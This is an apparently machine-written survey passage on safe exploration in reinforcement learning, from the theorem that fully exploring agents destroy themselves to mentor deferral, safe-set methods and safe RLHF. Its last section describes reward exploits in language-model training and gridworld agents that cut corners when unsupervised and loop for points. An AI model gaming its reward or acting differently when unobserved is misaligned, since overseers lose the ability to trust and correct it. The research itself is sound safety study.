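More testing does not necessarily produce better results. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out a hidden rule that changed partway through without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 with an average of 88 different tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 62 with 99, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53 with 113. GPT-6 Luna ran only 23 tests and scored 35. Scores rose by an average of 9.4 points across the models when the agents could also keep evidence from past cases, which they did not have to seek out.

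In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, the share of its budget a model used was also a poor guide to how many problems it solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 problems using 93% of its budget, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The DeepSeek and Kimi models used 90% of their budgets but solved only about a third as many problems as GPT-6 Astra.

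## The theorem that agents which explore enough to become optimal are destroyed or disabled

The agents in the previous section could always go on to the next task after wasting searches or missing better answers, but an agent that falls into a trap cannot recover. The Heaven or Hell problem in the first section showed that no agent can guarantee low regret where traps may exist. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that explore enough to meet this weaker standard in every possible environment. They prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or reach a point where it no longer can.

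### Optimal from here on

The theorem concerns agents that assume almost nothing about the world. An environment is any rule that uses the full history of actions, observations and rewards to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. The only restriction is that a computer program must be able to calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. These computable environments include worlds that have traps, change their rules over time or never repeat a situation exactly. The agent gets one run with no restarts, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

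The value of a policy at a given moment is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Let V* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that moment, and V the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards that an agent must meet in every environment of a given set:

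- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** V* − V tends to zero over time.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** the average of V* − V over all steps so far tends to zero.

Suppose one arm of a bandit succeeds two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. An agent that plays the worse arm only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets the weak standard, because the share of steps spent on that arm shrinks to zero. It fails the strong standard, because V drops below V* by the same amount every time it plays the worse arm.

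Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter note. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that kills itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on.

Simple exploration rules fail even these standards. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 1/t at step t will explore at those steps about once, on average, in its entire run. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe three agents that do better. A version of Thompson sampling picks a world at random according to its beliefs and acts optimally for that world for a while before picking again. BayesExp explores in bursts when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Both meet the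 weak standard. The third agent, Inq, explores at random moments, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from bursts of different lengths. It meets the strong standard if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate or in a similar way.

### Why the agent must try everything

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven". In the long run, the agent's value must stay below 1 by some fixed margin, so the agent cannot end up receiving near-perfect rewards forever. It may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep its value down.

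Suppose a robot passes a lever every day and has pulled it three times, with no benefit. The proof that it must pull the lever again has five steps:

1. Assume that the robot meets the strong standard but never pulls the lever a fourth time.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth pull, after which every reward is 1 for ever. This world is computable, because its program is the real world's program plus a counter.
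3. The robot never makes the fourth pull, so its experience gives it no way to distinguish the two worlds, and it behaves the same in both.
4. In the imaginary world, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the robot passes the lever. The robot's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, so the gap between them never closes.
5. The robot therefore fails the standard in the imaginary world. This contradicts the first step, because the standard covers every computable environment.

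The same argument works after any number of pulls, so the robot must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend it by induction to plans with several steps. Their "Try Everything" lemma applies when a situation keeps recurring and a program could recognise it from the agent's history. The agent will then, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

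To become optimal, the agent has to keep trying the lever even if it looks unpromising. A million useless pulls cannot rule out a world in which the next one brings perfect rewards, and the agent must do well in that world too.

### From trying everything to destruction

Now suppose that each pull has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the robot. The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. In general, if each trial destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving N trials is at most (1 − ε)^N. By the lemma, N grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero, and making the trials rarer only delays the agent's destruction.

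The robot can escape destruction only if the opportunity for it disappears. Under the theorem for strongly optimal agents, any event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, no recurring, recognisable situation remains from which a fixed plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, as staff at mental hospitals know. They accept that the term does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

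"Disabled" can also be the wrong word for an agent whose surroundings have become safer. If engineers improve the lever's wiring so that the chance of fire on the nth pull is 1/(n + 1)², half of the robots will survive for ever. The risk per pull eventually falls below any fixed level, so destruction by the lever counts as inaccessible, even though the surviving robots may be as capable as before.

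The proof does not depend on a particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that a human judge who read the agent's history would say something had destroyed it. The theorem also covers harm to others. If a strongly optimal agent keeps having opportunities to seriously injure a bystander, it will eventually cause such an injury.

For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, such as one step in 1,000. These agents can ignore an opportunity that appears only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

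Without the No Heaven assumption, an agent could in principle stop exploring, in effect freezing its policy, once it recognised that its designers would give it near-perfect rewards forever. The Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq would still explore, because all three try everything whether or not they can reach such a heaven.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Some agents give up the guarantee of becoming optimal and so avoid being destroyed or disabled. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. It explores only if it expects to gain more value by exploring than by not exploring.

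In Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example, the agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the uncertain action giving 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting time i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the probability that it gives 1 from the beginning is 1/4. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per time step.

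If the agent always takes the safe action, its value is 0.5. If it tries the uncertain action once at time 0, there is a 1/4 chance that it finds a reward of 1 and can keep it for ever. Otherwise it loses one reward and returns to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is higher than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

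Now suppose that the agent tries the uncertain action at time 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. Even if another try were certain to succeed in all the remaining worlds where the action eventually pays, its expected value would be at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

The agent therefore takes the safe action forever. By the same arithmetic, a single failure at time 9 or later makes it stop exploring. But if the uncertain action starts to give reward at time 1,000, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could from then on. The agent's choice was reasonable given its evidence, but the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

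AIXI, an ideal Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable worlds, also eventually stops exploring and fails even the weak standard, according to a proof by Laurent Orseau that Lattimore and Hutter cite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable, since an agent that explores enough to become optimal is destroyed or disabled. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful.

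Wei Dai, commenting on Cohen's online post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asks why the lesson is not simply to build Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replies that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Bayes-optimality therefore protects an agent only if its prior gives enough weight to the real dangers. For instance, suppose an agent believes that a lever has a 60% chance of bringing perfect rewards forever and a 40% chance of destroying the agent. It will give up a safe reward of 0.5 to pull the lever, because the expected value is 0.6.

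### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows what happens in the limit and gives no time scale. The number of dangerous trials must grow without bound, but it can grow very slowly. With the two Gaussian arms in the second section, an optimized bandit algorithm plays the worse arm about 8 ln T times in T rounds. If each of those plays had a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the risk would be about 10% over a million rounds and would not reach 50% until about 4 × 10³⁷ rounds.

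*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes that no computable policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a deterministic program cannot meet even the weak standard. For any such program, there is an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

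The argument still matters for real agents because the proof uses only a small part of the set of computable worlds, namely the true world and the imaginary ones in which one more try leads to heaven. If designers require an agent to do well eventually in all of these worlds, it has to try everything, whatever other worlds it can rule out.

An agent with trustworthy prior knowledge can exclude such worlds, so the theorem does not apply to it. One commenter on Cohen's post objects that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen agrees that an optimal policy exists for the true world, but replies that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

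Rohin Shah, who summarised the theorem for the Alignment Newsletter, argues that some exploration can be safe. A person trying a new food may not know whether it will taste good but can be confident that it is not poisonous. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow. Such an agent would not meet either standard of asymptotic optimality, because it would leave some plans untried. It would also need to acquire a reliable model of the dangers before it starts exploring.

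### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In the post, Cohen advises that an agent should not explore at all and should leave exploration to a person or some other trusted party. Cohen, Catt and Hutter design an agent called Mentee to do this. Mentee keeps beliefs about which world it is in and what policy its mentor follows. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions and their results.

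An earlier agent by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, shows most simply why this deferral fades. Its run consists of episodes, and the mentor takes over a whole episode with probability

p = η × expected information gain,

up to a maximum of 1, where η is a constant. The information the agent expects to collect in an episode this way is p times the expected gain, or at least p²/η. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite too. With 100 bits of initial uncertainty and η = 0.1 per bit, the agent expects this sum to be at most 10. That would allow, for example, 1,000 episodes with a 10% chance of deferring.

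Mentee has no episodes, so it estimates how much it could learn from the mentor over bursts of every length. It also uses recent values of this expected gain, which keeps the deferral probability from collapsing halfway through a burst. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The result requires Mentee's beliefs to include the mentor's true policy and Mentee's planning horizon to stay bounded.

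An approximate version of Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability per step, and a trap gave −30 on every step for ever. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It got more reward on average than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, which explored until they fell into traps. The test shows that an agent can outperform a safe but aimless mentor, though traps were the only danger and the mentor knew where all of them were.

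Mentee's guarantee does not cover all its actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen. The performance guarantee would still hold after such a failure, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor who took over inside a trap would do no better.

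*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this risk by making the agent plan for the worst case. The agent ranks possible worlds by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those worlds. Suppose a bold action has a value of 0.9 in a world with a probability of 90% and 0 in a world with a probability of 8%, while a cautious action has a value of 0.5 in both. With a threshold of 80%, the agent considers only the likelier world and acts boldly, but with a threshold of 95%, it considers both and acts cautiously.

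The pessimistic agent asks a mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do better. It asks less and less often, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Designers can make it pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they wish, it never causes an event that has not happened before. They must limit how complex these events can be, but they do not have to list them. An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, causes every event that remains accessible. The pessimistic agent needs an impractical amount of computation because its beliefs must cover a set of worlds large enough to include the true one.

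### What an advisor must know

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret from the start of the run, so falling into a trap counts in full. The agent can hand any decision to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that lead into a trap and have at least some small chance of taking the best action, but it can otherwise act almost at random.

The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, which carries a small risk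 of dropping the true one.

Unlike Mentee, this agent is certain to approach the best possible performance, even with a mediocre advisor. If it plans over about H steps, its average regret per step is of order H^(−1/4), and it delegates about H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, that means a loss of 3% and about 32 delegations. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is at least 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the horizon is longer than about a trillion steps. The method also requires a finite number of states, whereas a robot in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice.

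*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations by assuming that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds.

They first prove that this assumption is not enough. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The mentor knows the safe action for every section. A wrong action has, on average, only a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but an agent that asks for help in few of the sections has to guess in the rest. Over a million rounds it makes about 500,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million. Any agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that tends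 to zero can face a problem like this, with more sections than the number of questions it asks.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to be learned in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent can then use nearly the same method as the later algorithm from the first section, asking for help in unfamiliar situations. If one number describes each situation, the added risk of catastrophe over T rounds is of order T^(−1/3), and the number of questions is of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, those rates give a risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. If ten numbers describe each situation, the rates give a risk of about 50% and 720,000 questions, so the agent asks for help in most rounds.

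The later algorithm, by Plaut and colleagues, also works where actions change the state. Its regret includes the full loss from falling into Hell, because the agent is compared with a mentor that starts from the same initial state and follows a separate path. The algorithm has to judge perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

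### When no mentor is available

*Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains (does nothing) and gets a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive in the most familiar situation and changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

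If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that one action. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations that are familiar enough, and stops acting where results show the policy does harm. For any fixed distribution of situations, the algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero.

This works only if some situations are familiar enough to be safe to learn from, because when the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely find out whether the policy works, so it can do no better than abstain every time, even if the policy would have been harmless.

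## Robots that explore only within safety constraints

A robot can explore unfamiliar surroundings if its designers give it a safe starting point, such as a slow, cautious controller developed in a simulator. The robot can then search for a faster controller, as long as none of its experiments breaks a safety limit.

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

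maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d,

where J_reward and J_cost are the expected totals of reward and cost over an episode, and d is the safety budget. Many methods for constrained reinforcement learning aim to meet the limit only at the end of training. Primal-dual methods, for example, put a price on cost and raise it when the policy overspends, so the policy can break the limit until the price catches up. Safe exploration requires J_cost(π) ≤ d for every policy the agent runs, from the first episode to the last.

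The safety limit applies to the average cost per episode. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that collides once in 20 episodes counts as safe, and an agent that stays at the limit throughout training will have about 50 collisions in 1,000 episodes. The usual model also assumes that someone returns the robot to its starting position after each episode. For damage that nobody can repair, the limit would have to be close to zero.

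### How a safe region grows

Most safe exploration methods repeat the same loop:

1. Start from a policy, or a set of states, known to be safe.
2. Fit a model to the data so far, with a range of uncertainty around each prediction.
3. Run only plans that stay within the limit under every model in that range.
4. Use the new data to narrow the range, so that more plans pass the test.

Step 3 is pessimistic planning, and the states or policies that pass the test form the safe set. Step 4 works only if data from inside the safe set give some information about what lies outside it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that the safe set cannot keep growing without some assumption of this kind.

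A common choice is to assume a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a Mars rover. Each location has a safety score, which must not fall below a threshold h. If the score at location s′ is at least ℓ(s′), the rover can certify every location s for which

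ℓ(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

With a threshold of 0, a lower bound of 0.6 and L = 0.2 per metre, the rover can certify everything within three metres as safe. It then drives to the edge of that area, takes measurements there and extends the area again. If the lower bound at the edge is only 0.1, it can extend the area by only half a metre.

Murali and colleagues' algorithm certifies a location only if the robot can travel there and back by a safe route. This excludes places such as the level floor of a crater, where the robot would be safe but unable to climb out because the walls are too steep. The algorithm also keeps a wider, optimistic set of locations that might be safe, and takes measurements where the certified area borders on them.

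Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain. It never entered an unsafe square, while an earlier method did so once. The earlier method used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give both a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. The new algorithm needed 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method, but it extends the safe area more cautiously and needs more measurements. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new algorithm and 674 for the earlier method, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct squares.

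As the safe region grows, the robot collects more data and its model improves, which lets it certify a larger region as safe. Yang and colleagues show that this process ends in an equilibrium, where the region can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger region. The region may still be too small for the robot to do its task.

### A fallback policy for a race car

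*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives the agent a cautious "prior" policy that takes over when a new policy becomes too risky. The prior policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it has to satisfy the safety constraint under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. Unlike the mentors in the previous section, it is a program, so nobody has to be available to answer questions.

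In their algorithm, SOOPER, the new policy proposes an action at each step. Leaving out discounting, the agent takes that action only if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of the action and then the prior policy < d.

The robot may explore only if the cost it has already incurred, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, stays within its safety budget. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and has already used 4. Its model predicts that taking a shortcut and then following the prior policy will add 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 4. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the car may take the shortcut.

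The agent trains the new policy inside its learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handing over control wherever it can safely earn more by itself.

During this training, the agent also earns an intrinsic reward for visiting states where its model is uncertain. This helps it find higher rewards and widens the set of policies it can certify as safe. If the agent explored only with policies it had already certified, it might never collect the data needed to show that a better one is safe.

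Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that its regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. This bound is of little use for predicting learning speed in practice, because even if Γ grew only as the logarithm of N, the bound, ignoring constants, would exceed N for the first billion episodes.

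In five simulated tasks, the agent faced different dynamics from those its prior policy had trained under. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five and did at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within it. It also worked with camera images and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. They repeated the training five times. The final policy earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout.

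### Checking each plan against many models

Uncertainty penalties can make an agent too cautious, and exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both with an algorithm called SBSRL. It draws M possible models of the dynamics at random and accepts a policy only if

J_cost(π, model m) ≤ d − margin, for every m from 1 to M.

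Suppose the cost limit is 2 after subtracting the margin, and the agent has three models of a car, with high, medium and low grip on the road. The high- and medium-grip models predict a cost of 0 for a fast turn. The agent still rejects the turn, because the low-grip model predicts that the car will slide into the tyres at a cost of 5. If data from slower turns rule out low grip, the agent adjusts that model to fit the data, and the fast turn may become acceptable.

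The margin allows for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sampled model. The safety proof requires enough samples that at least one is likely to be close to the real dynamics. The number depends on B, a limit on how large and how uneven the errors in the initial model can be. With four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 9,000 samples for B = 2 and about 200 million for B = 3. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

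SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint, requiring the total uncertainty along the planned route to reach a threshold. The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that meet this threshold. If the best safe policy already meets it, the constraint has no effect. The agent stops exploring when no safe policy meets the threshold, which Vignola and colleagues prove happens after a finite number of episodes.

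On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the cost only under the average model broke the limit on both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than an earlier safe method that used its first three or five episodes only to explore.

SBSRL also ran three times on a real race car, starting with data from recorded drives. It improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had collisions with higher costs during training.

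### Better policies beyond an unsafe region

Suppose a machine runs safely at up to 40 revolutions per second, shakes itself apart between 40 and 60, and runs safely again above 60. An agent that starts at 20 and can test any speed directly will raise the speed in small steps and stop just below 40, because its measurements show the vibration getting worse and no safe test nearby can reveal that the vibration stops at 60. If output is proportional to speed and the machine could run at 80, the agent gets about half the output it could have had.

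Many guarantees are defined in a way that leaves out this loss. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims only for the best option that the agent can reach through safe trials. Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL's final policy is nearly as good as any policy connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. The agent in the example could meet either standard at just under 40 revolutions per second.

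SOOPER's regret bound makes a stronger comparison, measuring the agent against the best of all policies within the cost limit. But it assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as that best policy from every state. Under that assumption, the agent can go partway along an unfamiliar route and still rely on the prior policy to get out safely.

Without such a fallback, the agent needs separate evidence that the far region is safe, or it must be allowed to take risks. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) takes the second approach. Its algorithm may test any option that is plausibly safe, so it can search several separate regions but will sometimes break the safety limit.

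### Guarantees that depend on a guess

A proof of safety protects a robot only if the program on the robot meets the proof's conditions. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined this problem in SafeOpt, an influential algorithm from 2015 for tuning the settings of a controller or medical device. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict how well each setting will perform, and calculates a lower bound:

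lower bound = prediction − β × uncertainty.

It uses these bounds to decide which settings are safe to test, so safety depends on β. The theory gives a formula for β, but every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced it with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. In their simulation, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tested at least one unsafe setting with β = 2, and none did with the correct formula.

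The formula requires an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that rises with the size of the function's values and how sharply they vary. The true norm in the simulation was 10. When Fiedler and colleagues entered 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although they had set the permitted failure rate at 1%, or about 100 runs. But entering a very high number can make the margins so wide that the agent cannot certify any new settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the limit from what they know about a machine.

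Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, that takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. After measuring a performance of y, the agent certifies any setting for which

y − largest possible noise − L × distance ≥ h.

If the designer's limits on the noise and on L are correct, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting, however poor the Gaussian process's predictions are. Engineers can sometimes work out L from physics or a detailed simulation. LoSBO performed well in simulations, but it has not been proven to find the best setting it can safely reach.

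*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm during the run. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks a value near the top of the range of their norms. This estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. On six simulated control tasks, the algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its assumed norm was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when it was high. The new algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

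The proof behind this estimate assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the real distribution, so the designer still has to make an assumption about the unknown function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) needs no assumptions about the function that determines safety, but its guarantee allows violations up to a rate the designer chooses.

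The same criticism applies to the race-car experiments. The proofs for SOOPER and SBSRL assume a known limit on the norm, but on the cars both algorithms measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a set of neural networks. The proofs do not cover this method, so the evidence that the cars were safe comes from five training runs for SOOPER and three for SBSRL. An algorithm that broke its safety limit in 29% of runs, as SafeOpt did with β = 2, would still have a 19% chance of completing five runs without a violation and a 36% chance of completing three.

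### Safe exploration with human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from people's judgments of its answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise helpfulness while requiring every version of the model that produces answers during training to meet a standard of harmlessness. This includes the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tries in order to find out which changes help. The objective is

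helpfulness + η × log(margin),

where the margin is the amount by which harmlessness exceeds the required level and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the model away from the boundary. The algorithm also limits the size of each update so that the margin can shrink by at most half. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no version crosses the boundary.

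The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with other models simulating the human judges. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, about two-thirds of the gain from a primal-dual method, which reached 2.94. Every version of the model stayed within the safety limit, while 43.5% of the versions produced during primal-dual training broke it.

It also needed more than 500,000 judgments per update with the settings in this test, or over 150 million in 300 updates. The researchers kept the problem small by training only eight parameters, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually involves millions. Their bound on the number of judgments includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies that term by 32.

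The constraint covers average harmlessness as assessed by the judges, so a version of the model that meets it can still give some harmful answers. The algorithm also cannot correct for harm the judges miss.

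## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on a flawed reward

A language model in training may earn a high reward for a harmful answer if the judges overlook the harm. More exploration affects whether the model finds the intended behaviour, an exploit that earns the reward without that behaviour, or both, but it does not correct the flawed reward.

### Learning from a group of attempts

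Developers often train language models with group-based policy optimisation, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how their rewards compare. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts earn 47, 47, 47 and 41. The average is 45.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.6, so the three better attempts each have an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

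The model also learns nothing directly from attempts it never makes. Over 10,000 attempts, a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear about ten times, but one with a probability of one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing at all. This applies to both the intended solution and the exploit. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to a model's "motivations", the internal features that guide its behaviour across many situations. The reward can only evaluate motivations that influence the model's behaviour during exploration.

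Rewarding one behaviour can still make another more likely, because all of a model's behaviours share one network. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model on chains of symbol-rewriting steps and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model then solved problems held out of training, so a model can produce a solution that was never rewarded if it generalises from solutions that were.

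Behaviours that are common at the start have a large advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the expected push towards a behaviour is proportional to

its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model uses an exploit in 10% of its attempts and the intended solution in 0.1%. Both get a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0. Training then reinforces the exploit 100 times as strongly as the intended solution. Once the exploit makes up 99% of attempts, the average reward is about 0.99, so the intended solution is hardly better than average and gets almost no reinforcement. The intended solution would then have to earn clearly more than the exploit to displace it.

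### Observed and hidden reward

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small grid puzzles to study such problems. Each puzzle has an observed reward, on which the agent trains, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In most of them, reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs 1. Observed and hidden reward differ in these two:

- **Absent Supervisor:** A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is being watched. It loses 30 points on the forbidden square only when watched, but the hidden score always deducts them.
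- **Boat Race:** The agent should sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, so it can also collect points by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The hidden score counts only progress round the track.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent and to move back and forth in Boat Race.

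In other puzzles the two rewards are the same, but exploration itself causes problems. In Whisky and Gold, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the gold, which earns 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random. Away from the walls, it then gets only one square closer to the gold every ten steps on average, so the delay soon loses the agent more than 5 points. Rainbow drank the whisky when it learned by Q-learning but avoided it when it learned by SARSA, because, as in cliff walking, only SARSA takes the agent's own random actions into account.

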